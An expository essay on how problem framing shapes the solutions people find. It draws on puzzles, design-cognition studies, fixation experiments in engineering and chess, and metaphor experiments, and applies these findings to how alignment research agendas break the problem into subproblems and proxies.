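# How problem framing in alignment research shapes which solutions look available

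## What is a problem frame, and what makes a problem ill-structured?

Problem framing means deciding which features of a situation matter and what result would count as success. Psychologists and design researchers have studied it for decades, in puzzles and in the work of architects and engineers. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, the goal "make AI safe" is too vague to work on directly. Researchers have to turn it into smaller, more precise problems, and how they do this affects which answers they look for and what they measure.

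### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black posed a puzzle about a 64-square chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed, which leaves 62 squares. If each domino covers two squares that share an edge, can 31 dominoes cover the board?

The obvious way to start is to place dominoes, on a real board or mentally, and backtrack when they stop fitting. The solver keeps getting stuck, but each failure rules out only one of a vast number of arrangements, so the solver cannot tell whether the task is impossible or just hard.

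Counting the squares of each colour quickly shows that 31 dominoes cannot cover the board. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so if both missing corners are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain. A domino always covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each. The count also explains why attempts to cover the board keep failing at the end. Once 30 dominoes are down, the two squares left are both black, and the last domino cannot cover them because black squares never share an edge.

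The same gap between the two approaches appears in automated proof. In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote the puzzle in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations, and proposed it as a hard case for automated proof. Resolution is a standard method of automated proof, and the work it requires on McCarthy's version grows exponentially with the size of the board. Proof assistants that can express the colour argument can handle the puzzle directly.

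In experiments published in 1990, Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied how people get from laying dominoes to counting colours. Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich (1995) recount in *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?* that the fast solvers noticed sooner which features of the puzzle never change, and noticed a wider range of them. The most important thing to notice was that a domino always covers one square of each colour, while the two missing squares share a colour. People who noticed this almost always went on to prove the puzzle impossible.

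Kaplan and Simon explained their result as a search on two levels. The solver looks for a solution within one representation of the puzzle and, if that seems to lead nowhere, looks for another representation. Nobody can try every possible representation, so rules of thumb such as "notice what stays the same" narrow the search for one. Wolf and colleagues object that no observation could count against this theory, because even a person who never changed representation would fit it, as someone whose search for representations had only one option. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine the finding about fast solvers, which Wolf and colleagues want to keep. They suggest that people may solve the puzzle mainly by noticing the colour mismatch, and use the new representation only to express it. If so, people who have missed the mismatch should struggle even when told which representation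 to use.

Prior knowledge makes the step easier. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019) found that chess players solved the puzzle more often than people who do not play chess, though they felt less of the "Aha!" that usually comes with such a solution. On another insight puzzle, which used eight coins and did not draw on chess knowledge, the players struggled about as much as the non-players. Their advantage therefore seems to come more from readily available knowledge than from a general talent for seeing problems in new ways.

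A **frame** is a way of seeing a situation that determines what the problem is, what matters in it and what would count as a solution. In the example, someone laying dominoes cares about positions and sees a full board as the solution, while someone counting colours can mostly ignore positions and accept a proof of impossibility as an answer. The **problem space** is the set of ways the problem may be understood, here as a matter of placing or of counting. The **solution space** is the set of answers under consideration. For the person laying dominoes, it contains only arrangements of dominoes. The right answer, that the board cannot be covered, lies outside it, and that person will reach it only by trying every arrangement.

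(Simon used "problem space" more narrowly, for all the states a solver can represent or reach within one way of setting the problem up. "Representation" will do for that here.)

A good frame has limits, and it need not be the only one. The mathematician Shmuel Winograd proved without colours that dominoes cannot cover the cut board. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the row below. The same reasoning shows that an odd number of vertical dominoes cross each of the seven boundaries between rows, so their total is odd. The same argument for columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total number of dominoes must therefore be even, but covering the board takes 31.

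If exactly two squares are missing, counting colours always gives the right answer, because dominoes can cover the rest if the two squares differ in colour and cannot if they match. When more squares are missing, some boards have equal numbers of black and white squares but still can't be covered, and someone who only counts colours won't notice.

### Simon's ill-structured problems

For all its difficulty, the chessboard puzzle comes with clear rules and a clear test of success. Most problems outside puzzle books do not. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, set out six marks of a well-structured problem:

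1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it.
2. At least one representation can hold the starting point, the goal and every state the solver might reach or consider on the way.
3. Representations can also hold the moves, including moves that the rules forbid but the solver may want to think about.
4. They can hold whatever the solver may learn about the problem.
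5. If solving the problem means acting on the outside world, they predict the effects of those actions with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

An **ill-structured problem** is one whose goal, permitted moves or test of success is not fully specified at the start. Simon thought that structure was a matter of degree and depended on the solver. A problem may have plenty of structure for a powerful computer but very little for a person with a pencil. He even said that the world contains hardly any well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that someone has formalized before the solver begins.

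Even proving theorems in formal logic, which looks like the safest example of a well-structured problem, fails the fourth mark for some solvers. A problem that is hopeless in its original representation may be easy for a solver who can bring in knowledge from another representation. The rules of the chessboard problem likewise mention squares and dominoes but not colour, which the solution depends on.

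Simon drew a different kind of example from chess. Every position has a best move, but in practice no program can compute it. Programmers instead use an evaluation function, a formula that scores positions, and have the program look for the move with the highest score. This substitute problem is well-structured, but the highest-scoring move can be far from the move that wins, as it often was for the chess programs of 1973.

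Simon put the design of a house at the ill-structured end of the scale. The architect begins with no definite test of a good house and no list of possible designs. Even the materials are open, and Simon's examples include ice and camel's hides. The architect can only partly predict the finished building from drawings and models. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, for example, often leaked, and Simon doubted that Wright intended this.

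Architects still finish houses, and Simon's explanation of how they do it is the part of his account that matters most for research. The architect divides the design into a floor plan and a structure, then divides the structure into parts such as support, roofing and utilities, until each part is small enough to have a clear test. For example, a heating system must hold the house at 70 degrees when the temperature outside is five below zero. The architect remembers or looks up the requirements for each part as it comes up. At any given moment, the architect is working on something quite definite while the whole design remains open, which is why Simon calls the problem "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large."

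Simon acknowledged that people who solve the pieces of a problem separately tend to neglect how the pieces affect one another. A later decision may undo an earlier one whose reasons everybody has forgotten. The finished design may pass every final test that someone thinks to run and still violate a requirement it met earlier, and some requirements never come to mind. Making the pieces as self-contained as possible reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. Large organizations also use meetings to coordinate the pieces. In a description of British battleship design that Simon quoted, some fourteen departments had a say in the final arrangements, and they held round-table conferences when their requirements turned out to overlap.

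### Wicked problems and problem setting

In the same year, the design theorist Horst Rittel and the city planner Melvin Webber took a much less hopeful view in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), where they called public policy problems such as poverty and crime "wicked". A **wicked problem** has no definitive formulation, because planners can't say what the problem is without already having some idea of the remedy. It also has no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of money or patience. Its answers can be judged better or worse but not true or false, and people with different interests will judge them differently. Every serious attempt has consequences that nobody can undo, so planners can't practise first.

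Simon's ill-structured problems share several of these features. He too stressed that a move in a real game, unlike a move in thought, is irrevocable. But for Rittel and Webber, wicked problems differ in kind from the "tame" ones of mathematics and engineering, and methods that suit tame problems mislead planners who apply them to policy. Simon saw no real boundary between the two and no need for a new kind of problem solving. Their examples explain some of the disagreement, since Rittel and Webber's tame problems include a chess player looking for checkmate in five moves, whereas Simon was thinking of a whole game. Much of it is substantive, though, because Simon's architect lacks information and computing power, while Rittel and Webber's planner also lacks agreement, which more computing power would not provide.

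Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work, used the term **problem setting** for what happens before there is a problem to solve. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), quoted in Kelly and Gero's *Reviewing the concept of design frames towards a cognitive model* (2022), he described it as naming what deserves attention and framing the setting in which to consider it. Choosing the means is a technical matter when the ends are clear, but no technique can settle the question when people are confused about their ends or the ends conflict. Somebody first has to frame the situation.

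Schön aimed this partly at Simon, whose science of design, he complained, applied only to "well-formed problems already extracted from situations of practice". The complaint is about half right. Simon's 1973 model does include a process that keeps changing the problem during the work, as the solver recognizes something familiar and recalls what they know about it. But Simon said little about how this process works, and Dorst calls it unspecified in *The Problem of Design Problems*. Dorst also faults Schön for never explaining how people make frames or what a good one would look like, and for seeming to ignore whatever structure a task may have before anyone frames it. In Dorst's view, some requirements are hard facts that designers have to find out and live with, while others take shape only as designers try out solutions, which design researchers call co-evolution.

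Researchers have used the word "frame" loosely since Schön, and Kelly and Gero find three meanings in the design literature. Some researchers mean a set of concepts in a designer's head, others mean an outward statement of the problem, such as a brief or a sketch, and a third group means a tool for thinking that combines the statement with how people use it. Which meaning researchers choose affects what an experiment can show. Those who treat a frame as a statement can give different frames to different groups of students and compare the results. Those who treat it as something in the head have to infer it from what designers say and do. From here on, "frame" means a way of seeing a problem, whether one person holds it or a team shares it. A written brief expresses a frame, but two people who read the same brief may form different ones.

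### Alignment as an ill-structured problem

The goal of alignment is to build AI systems that pursue what people intend, and that still do so as they become more capable. Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) include it in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, and hope for partial solutions to sharpened versions of the ten. Whether alignment is wicked in Rittel and Webber's sense is disputed, but by Simon's criteria it is certainly ill-structured. Nobody has a definite test that separates an aligned system from one that merely behaves well while people are watching, can list the possible designs in advance, or can predict with complete accuracy what a system will do once millions of people use it. So researchers proceed much as Simon's architect does. An **alignment agenda** is a research programme that states what must be solved for AI to be safe and how its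 authors plan to solve it. They usually divide the goal into **subproblems**, smaller problems that people can work on separately. They often measure progress on a subproblem with a **proxy**, a measurable stand-in for the thing they care about, as the evaluation function was for winning at chess. Suppose a team wants AI systems that do not deceive their users. Its subproblem might be detecting false answers, and its proxy might be a detector's accuracy on a thousand questions whose answers the team already knows. The work then depends on a **linking assumption**, the claim that success on the subproblem or proxy would bring the original goal closer. Here, the assumption is that a detector that does well on those questions will also catch a system that misleads someone in ordinary use, where nobody has the answer to check against.

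## What do studies of expert designers show about framing?

Designers deal with ill-structured problems for a living, and researchers have recorded how they do it since the late 1960s. In a **think-aloud study**, also called a protocol study, participants say what they are thinking while they work, and researchers then use the transcripts to see what participants paid attention to and when. One influential think-aloud study was about litter on Dutch trains.

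### Nine designers and a litter bin

In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine industrial designers two and a half hours each to design a "litter disposal system" for a new train in the Netherlands. All worked for consultancies and had between five and twenty years' experience. Each worked alone, thinking aloud in front of two cameras. An experimenter sat nearby with a set of information sheets, each on a single topic, such as production techniques or a survey of passengers. The designers had to ask for the information they wanted, so the recordings show what each one thought worth asking.

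The nine designers read the same brief but interpreted the assignment differently. Some began by deciding whether they were designing something new or improving the existing bin. Others began by deciding whether the interests of the manufacturer, the railway, the passengers or the cleaners should come first.

Designer 3 questioned the brief. In the 26th minute, this designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor of the train, then asked whether that would fall outside the assignment, adding that assignments are often too narrow. The designer then realized that trains already have a kind of litter system, the toilets. The designer was shocked to learn that these emptied straight onto the rails and decided to change that too. The next idea was a container that would suck in all the litter and compress it. After some sketching, the designer asked to talk to Dutch Railways about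 this interpretation of the job.

Designer 4 first widened the assignment and then narrowed it. In the 20th minute, this designer noticed that the brief asked for a litter "system", so the task now covered both the bin and how to get the litter out of the train. Later, because time was short, the designer gave up on a new emptying method, kept the railway's existing one, and dropped an idea for building the bin into the seat.

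Five design teachers from Delft, all practising designers, scored the nine concepts from 1 to 10. Designer 4 came first overall with 7.0 and designer 3 second with 6.6, and designer 3 also scored highest for creativity. Dorst and Cross saw all nine designers reinterpret the assignment, including those who scored badly, so reinterpretation alone can't explain why these two scored higher.

Dorst and Cross report a correlation of only 0.32 between the judges' creativity scores and their overall scores, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without designer 8, whose concept scored second highest for creativity and lowest overall, the correlation rises to 0.8. (The judges' published average scores give about 0.45 for all nine designs, though they do give 0.8 for the remaining eight.) With so few designs, one unusual concept can change the correlation greatly. The safest conclusion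 is that experienced judges can find a design original and still think it is bad.

### Thirty people with the same original idea

The information sheets mentioned newspapers in several places. Newspapers made up 40% of what was in the bins, passengers sometimes left them on the luggage racks, and cleaners complained about having to collect them. The railway also wanted a greener image and was considering recycling. Together, these facts suggest collecting newspapers separately from other litter.

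All nine designers had this idea, reported it as original, and made it a key feature of their design. They were convinced it would beat any competitor's. In earlier research by Christiaans, all 21 students who worked on the same assignment had thought of it too.

The idea was new to each designer, in that none had got it from the existing bin or from one another. But their excitement was a poor indicator of whether other people would think of it. Dorst and Cross suspect that certain kinds of information make a step like this easy, and the researchers had prepared the information for this study themselves. Designers who had the same idea still produced different designs. Several attached a newspaper holder to the litter bin, while another put a rack on the end wall of each passenger compartment.

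### How a partial solution changes the problem

Dorst and Cross used the newspaper idea to explain **co-evolution**, the pattern in which a partial solution changes the understanding of the problem, which in turn changes the solution. The term comes from Maher, who had modelled design on computers and borrowed the idea from biology, where two species can shape each other's evolution. In the train study, it worked roughly like this:

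1. The designer explores the problem by asking a fairly standard set of questions, about the client's capabilities and budget for example. Experience has taught the designer what answers to expect, so surprising ones stand out. Some designers put the surprising sheets in a small stack.
2. The designer notices that several of the surprises are about newspapers and groups them together. Part of the problem now has a structure.
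3. This suggests part of a solution. If newspapers are so much trouble to put into a bin and get out again, why put them in at all?
4. The designer develops the partial solution by working out what a newspaper rack might look like and where it could go, sometimes drawing on earlier projects.
5. The rack changes the problem. The designer might now see the assignment as handling two kinds of litter, and checks whether this fits the ideas already on paper.
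6. The designer revises the solution to suit the new problem, and carries on in this way until the two fit.

Simon's architect also keeps changing the problem, mostly by remembering requirements as they become relevant. In co-evolution, some of these changes come from attempting a solution, because the designer may not see what is missing from the brief until they have to find room for a rack. The students in the earlier research lacked the expectations that experience provides. They tried to absorb all the information and then put it in order, rather than checking it for surprises.

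Nine people working alone under time limits may not be typical of designers, so Wiltschnig, Christensen and Ball (2013) looked for co-evolution in a professional engineering project, where 19 expert designers worked in small groups on a task that spanned two years. According to a later review by two of the researchers, *Advancing an understanding of design cognition and design metacognition* (Ball and Christensen, 2019), co-evolution episodes accounted for 12% of the design activity. In 73% of these episodes, the designers analysed a requirement and then attempted a solution. In 19%, an attempted solution led them back to the requirements, which they often changed. In two thirds of the episodes, people built on each other's proposals, which a study of lone designers would miss.

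These figures are weaker evidence for co-evolution than they seem. Designers who defined their problem first and solved it afterwards would also go from requirements to solutions. Only the 19% show a solution changing the problem, and if all episodes were about equally long, they make up roughly 2% of the team's activity. Such moments could still matter a lot, since changing one requirement can redirect months of work, but counting episodes can't show whether they did.

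More recent research also finds that framing continues after a project starts. Parsons and Shukla (2025), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, studied 11 expert designers of data visualizations through design exercises, interviews and diaries kept during real projects. The designers often changed their minds about the problem after trying a solution, or because a chart raised an ethical concern or conveyed the wrong message. Framing does seem to decline eventually. Casakin, Goldstein and Gero (2026), in *Framing and reframing in design*, used a language-processing model to track frames in architecture students' conversations, and found that framing peaked while the students were exploring and declined as their solutions settled.

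### What experts do differently

If experts owe some of their success to framing, they should frame problems differently from beginners. *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) describes a test of this by Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983). Participants had to imagine that they headed the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and were responsible for raising crop yields, which had been low for several years. The participants were political scientists who specialized in the Soviet Union, political scientists who specialized in other regions, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

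Both groups of political scientists spent a lot of time working out the problem, then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and undergraduates spent little time on the problem and proposed many concrete solutions. Only the Soviet specialists supported their proposals with long chains of argument. The habit of working on the problem first seems to come from training in a discipline, and people can apply it to parts of the discipline they don't know well. Being a scientist was not enough, since the chemists did no better than the undergraduates. However, Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the skill but lacked the political knowledge to use it.

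Atman, Adams and colleagues (2007), in *Engineering design processes*, asked 19 expert engineers to design a playground while thinking aloud, and compared them with 26 first-year and 24 final-year students who had done the same task earlier. The experts spent more time on "problem scoping", or working out what the task involved, and gathered more information on a wider range of topics. But they also spent more time on every other stage, so the comparison can't show that scoping in particular sets experts apart.

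Spending more time on the problem isn't always better, either. In an earlier study of engineering students by the same group, first-year students who spent a large share of their time defining the problem produced poor designs, while final-year students who did more scoping produced better ones. Ball and Christensen conclude that successful designers learn to balance the two activities. Cross (2018), in *Expertise in Professional Design*, describes the extreme case of an architect with a tumour in the right prefrontal cortex, whom Goel and Grafman studied in 2000. The architect understood the task of redesigning a laboratory and still had the relevant knowledge, but he spent a huge amount of time structuring the problem and produced only three basic, incomplete proposals and an inadequate final one. A healthy architect with similar experience structured the problem first, moved on to designing,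 and returned to the problem from time to time.

Valkenburg and Dorst (1998), which design researchers often cite as evidence that reframing helps, compared a successful team of industrial design students with an unsuccessful one. According to Cross's *Design Cognition*, the successful team used five frames one after another, while the unsuccessful team used only one and spent much more time identifying features of the problem than developing solutions. This fits the idea that reframing leads to better designs, but a comparison of two teams can't establish it. Progress may also lead to reframing, because a team that is making progress keeps meeting new questions and may need new frames to deal with them.

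There is also evidence for sticking with a frame. Cross reports that outstanding engineers and architects often choose a guiding theme early and pursue it stubbornly. This can serve them badly. In one study of experienced mechanical engineers, designers who had found major problems in a proposal often patched it when they could have looked for a better one. Whether persistence is a strength therefore depends on the quality of the frame, which designers can't fully judge at the time. (Experiments on fixation test more directly whether a familiar example narrows people's ideas.)

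A simpler reason students sometimes persist is that they don't think they are allowed to change the problem. Storm, van Maanen and Gonçalves (2019), in *Reframing the Design Process*, ran two workshops on co-evolution for final-year bachelor's students in design. Before the workshops, the students treated the problem as fixed once they had defined it, even when they later found information that didn't fit. One had thought it too risky to switch between problem and solution. Another was relieved to learn that going back to the problem while working on solutions was "not that strange".

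The evidence for this is thin. Twenty-one students attended the first workshop, but Storm and colleagues interviewed only the nine who came back. By then the researchers had taught these students that problems should change during the work, which may have affected how they described their earlier habits. A more recent study, *Assumption-making in ill-structured problems* (Kashyap and Singh, 2026), gives similar evidence without relying on such recollections. In that study, 22 students received short and long versions of open-ended problems. They often carried their interpretations of the short version over to the long one, a tendency that Kashyap and Singh call "assumptive inertia".

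Experienced designers seem to move more freely between exploring new ideas and consolidating the ones they have. *Framing the fuzzy* (2026) reports interviews with 12 designers with at least five years' practice, who were also given problems to frame in real time. It distinguishes three ways in which they alternated between exploring and consolidating, all of which drew on experience. But the study had no beginners for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of this pattern is due to expertise.

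### How far to trust these studies

Fairly strong evidence shows that experienced designers change the problem as they work. Researchers have seen this in laboratory recordings, diaries and a two-year engineering project, across very different kinds of design. It is much less certain that changing the problem makes designs better.

Cross notes that many results come from studies of one person or a handful of people, and that researchers have usually not repeated these studies. Ball and Christensen add that much design research lacks adequate controls. Few studies randomly assign designers to reframe or not, so a designer who reframes well may simply be a better designer.

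Thinking aloud also captures only some of what designers think. Cross calls the method extremely weak at recording non-verbal thought, which is a serious gap because designers work largely by drawing. Designers' later accounts of their ideas can also be unreliable. Philippe Starck, who designed a famous lemon squeezer for Alessi, said that the idea came to him as a vision while he was eating squid in a restaurant. Lloyd and Snelders examined his interviews and the sketches he had made on the restaurant's placemat. They concluded that he had drawn an analogy with the squid and then developed it using other objects he remembered. The recordings of the train designers are better evidence than Starck's story because they don't rely on anyone's memory.

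Short laboratory tasks can shape the behaviour researchers want to study. Designer 4 gave up the idea of building the bin into the seat because of a deadline the researchers had set. On a real project, the designer might have spent another week on the idea or asked the client whether it was worth pursuing.

The biggest limitation is that nobody built the bins, so the judges saw only a redrawn sketch of each concept, for 15 seconds at a time, with a one-sentence explanation of how it worked. Their overall scores agreed reasonably well, with a reliability of 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. But judges with similar training can agree and still be wrong about how passengers will behave. Installing the nine designs in trains and weighing the litter left on the floor might have produced quite a different ranking.

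### What carries over to research

Research resembles design in some relevant ways. Scientists also start with questions that turn out to be badly posed, and a first experiment, like a first sketch, can expose a missing requirement. Both also depend on noticing surprises. Schunn and Anderson point out that the rule of thumb "investigate surprising phenomena" is useful only to scientists who know enough about a field to have expectations. Forming such expectations may be especially hard in a young field such as alignment, where researchers have few finished projects from which to learn what is normal.

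General research skills seem to transfer between topics better than practical knowledge does. Schraagen's *How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* describes a study in which psychologists and students designed an experiment on what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola, compared with Pepsi and another brand. Schunn and Anderson recount that psychologists from other specialties were about as systematic as those who studied the senses. They made sure they understood the problem, chose a type of experiment and then worked out the details. But other specialists judged the specialists' designs to be much better. The outsiders' experiments were logical but unlikely to work in practice.

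Schunn and Anderson then ran a study closer to ordinary science. They asked 4 memory researchers, 6 other psychologists and 30 undergraduates to find out which of two theories explains why people remember material better when they study it at longer intervals. Participants designed experiments on a computer, which simulated the results, and they could use those results to plan the next experiment. Both groups of psychologists shared many skills that the undergraduates lacked. This is encouraging for researchers who move into a new area, but they will rarely get results as quickly or reliably as these participants did.

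Agreement on a framing can also mislead. Thirty people thought of collecting newspapers separately after getting their information from the same source. If thirty researchers who have read the same papers frame a problem the same way, their agreement may likewise reflect the papers more than the problem.

Designers' willingness to settle for a good solution carries over less well to research. In experiments by Lawson that Cross describes, scientists tried to discover the structure of a problem, while architects produced one promising solution after another until they had an acceptable one. First-year students of science and architecture did not differ in this way, so the habits probably come from training. The architects' approach makes sense when someone can tell whether a solution is acceptable, but in research nobody may be able to tell yet.

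Designers can also simplify a problem in ways that researchers can't always do safely. Designer 4 narrowed the assignment by keeping the railway's existing method of emptying bins, and a client could have looked at the narrower assignment and the resulting design and objected. A team also narrows its task when it tests a deception detector only on questions whose answers the team already knows. But if the detector misses deception in the cases the team left out, its users may not find out for years, whereas a railway could see within days whether passengers were using a newspaper rack as intended.

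## Does the frame itself change which solutions people find?

To test whether the frame itself affects the result, which watching designers at work can't show, researchers need to give similar people the same problem, vary how they present it, and compare the results. Some experiments add an example solution, some use a problem that brings a familiar solution to mind, and some change only the wording. Many study **fixation**, which means staying with a familiar idea or approach when better ones are available.

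### Engineers and a bad peanut sheller

In 1991, Jansson and Smith ran the first experiments on fixation in engineering design. They asked student designers to work alone on problems such as a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* recounts that half of the designers received only the written problem, while the other half also saw a picture of an example design. The examples had deliberate flaws, some of which contradicted the brief. Designers who saw them produced a narrower range of designs and tended to repeat the flaws, even when the researchers told them to avoid particular features.

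Students might copy a bad example because they don't know enough to see what is wrong with it. Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010), in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, tested people who should have known better. At a workshop in 2008, they gave 31 participants, mostly engineering faculty, 45 minutes to think of devices for shelling peanuts in places such as Haiti and West Africa, without electricity. They offered a prize for the most ideas, and assigned people to three groups largely at random:

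- Nine people saw only the problem.
- Twelve also saw an example, a petrol-driven press that crushed the shells but didn't separate them from the nuts. It was complex, costly and likely to damage the peanuts.
- Ten saw the press along with material meant to counteract it, including some analogies and a list of energy sources.

People who saw only the press had fewer ideas than people who saw no example. The published test statistic implies a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, but an estimate from 21 people is rough. The first group's designs also shared more features with the press, and more of them ran on petrol engines. People who saw no example thought of some of the same features, so shared features alone don't prove copying, but the difference between the groups suggests it. The extra material seemed to reduce fixation, but the evidence for this is weaker, and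 several of those comparisons were not statistically significant.

Telling participants not to copy an example doesn't always stop them. Linsey and colleagues describe experiments by Ward and co-workers in which this instruction made no significant difference, which suggests that participants don't copy just because they think the researchers want them to. But Chrysikou and Weisberg, using Jansson and Smith's examples, eliminated the copying effect with instructions that also pointed out the examples' flaws. Explicit criticism may therefore help more than a request to be original.

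These experiments are shorter than professional projects. In the University of Cambridge's *Thinking inside the box*, the engineering researcher Nathan Crilly points out that little is known about fixation among experienced teams on long projects with conflicting objectives. Over several months, a team may escape a bad example or become more committed to it.

### Chess masters and a familiar checkmate

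Psychologists studied fixation long before design researchers did. In 1942, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out quantities of water with three jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

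Luchins gave people five problems that could all be solved by the same method. Over 80% of them kept using that method when a shorter one was available. He then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the first five problems. Psychologists call this the **Einstellung effect**, after a German word for a mental set.

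The water-jug participants had practised on only five problems. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2007) tested whether the effect also occurs in people with years of practice. They showed 34 strong chess players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that all good players know. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win.

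All of them noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who didn't find the three-move win saw the position again with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter win. A further 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

| Skill level | Players | Found the three-move win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate ruled out |
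|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

With the smothered mate available, the experts below grandmaster level did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did without it, who would normally have almost no chance of beating them. The groups were small (the Masters' 18% is two players out of 11), so the gap is approximate, but the researchers found similar gaps with other positions. Twelve experts who saw both solutions underestimated the effect, predicting that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter win when none did.

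The grandmasters' success counts against the idea that expertise makes people rigid. Among these experts, the more skilled players were less likely to miss the better solution.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, tracked the eyes of chess experts to find out why some players missed the three-move win. According to the same researchers' later summary, *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), they used two new groups of Candidate Masters. Everyone in the group without the smothered mate found the three-move win, and nobody in the other group did. The players who missed it said they were looking for a shorter solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate, and they spent little time looking at the squares they needed for the three-move win.

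The familiar idea also slowed experts down after it had stopped being useful. Experts who saw only the version without the smothered mate solved it in 37 seconds, while comparable experts who had already seen the original took 78 seconds, even though they knew the position better.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

An example design or a familiar checkmate is a solution, not a frame, but it may also change how people frame the problem. An engineer who has seen the press may start to think of the job as crushing shells. Experiments on metaphor, by contrast, change the description of the problem without supplying a solution.

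In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime statistics were the same in both versions. When the researchers asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" readers mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or more jails, compared with 56% of the "virus" readers. The remaining readers in both groups favoured finding the causes of crime or making social reforms, such as better schools.

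Four online experiments looked more closely at the effect:

- Changing a single word still made a difference. Among 253 people, 71% of those who read "beast" proposed enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus".
- The word alone was not enough. People who gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor proposed enforcement equally often.
- The metaphor also affected what people wanted to find out. When 178 people chose one issue to investigate, 40% of the "beast" readers chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of the "virus" readers.
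- The effect on what people chose to investigate disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor shapes how people interpret what they read next. A phrase such as "defense systems have weakened" could suggest either poor policing or poor public health. Hardly anyone said the metaphor had influenced them (3% in the first experiment), and most credited the statistics instead.

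Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that these experiments had no neutral version, so they added one that called crime "a problem". They also tested versions without the phrases that could reinforce the metaphor, such as the one about weakened defences. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of their four experiments, which had 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants. In the largest, which had enough participants to detect a small effect, 53% of people who read the "beast" version ranked an enforcement measure first, compared with 55% for "virus" and 56% for "problem".

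Two experiments asked for people's views before and after they read a report about crime. In both, support for enforcement rose whichever word the report used. On a scale from 0 to 2, average support rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States. However, the first question was about crime in the country's top ten cities and the second was about the city in the report, so the different question may explain some of the change.

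Most participants in the 2011 experiments wrote their own proposals, but Steen and colleagues asked people to rank five policies, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had done in a second set of studies, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013). Three of the five policies counted as enforcement, including neighbourhood watch schemes and community outreach, which many people might see as prevention. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) then reported that public opinion on crime had shifted since the pair's earlier work, and found the metaphor effect again in two new experiments.

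The fixation results are therefore much more reliable than the metaphor results, even though the metaphor experiments vary the frame most directly. Several independent groups have found that people miss better solutions when they already have a concrete one in mind, whether they are solving water-jug puzzles, playing chess or designing engineering products. A single word may sometimes change what people propose, but an effect that disappears in a sample of over a thousand is either small or depends on conditions nobody has identified. Most of the participants also worked alone, and teams of people, or AI research agents that converge on similar ideas, may behave differently.

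### Three ways a frame can affect the outcome

A frame can limit where people search, as it does for someone laying dominoes on the mutilated chessboard. *Expertise as mental set* (1998) reports that knowledge can have a similar effect. It used puzzles in which people look for a word that links several others. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse when a puzzle seemed to call for a baseball term but the answer wasn't one. If the problem is a narrow search, showing people more options should help, which may be why the list of energy sources seemed to help the engineers.

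A frame can change what people notice. The chess players had all the information they needed on the board, but they looked mostly at what fitted the solution they already had. Giving people more options may not help, because they may still examine them with the old solution in mind. Moving the bishop worked because it removed the old solution.

Eye movements need careful interpretation, though. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, point out that a player may return to a familiar area to work out how a new move would affect the pieces there. In their experiment, the experts who found the best move made short, frequent visits to the familiar area, while those who missed it stayed longer on each visit.

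The frame can affect when people stop searching. After finding the smothered mate, the Candidate Masters looked for something shorter for a median of 8 seconds before giving up. When the smothered mate was no longer possible, they took 120 seconds on average to find the three-move win. Some might have found it in the original position if they had kept looking for two minutes. But stopping early can't explain why some players succeeded and others didn't, since successful Masters took about 10 seconds and unsuccessful ones about 8.

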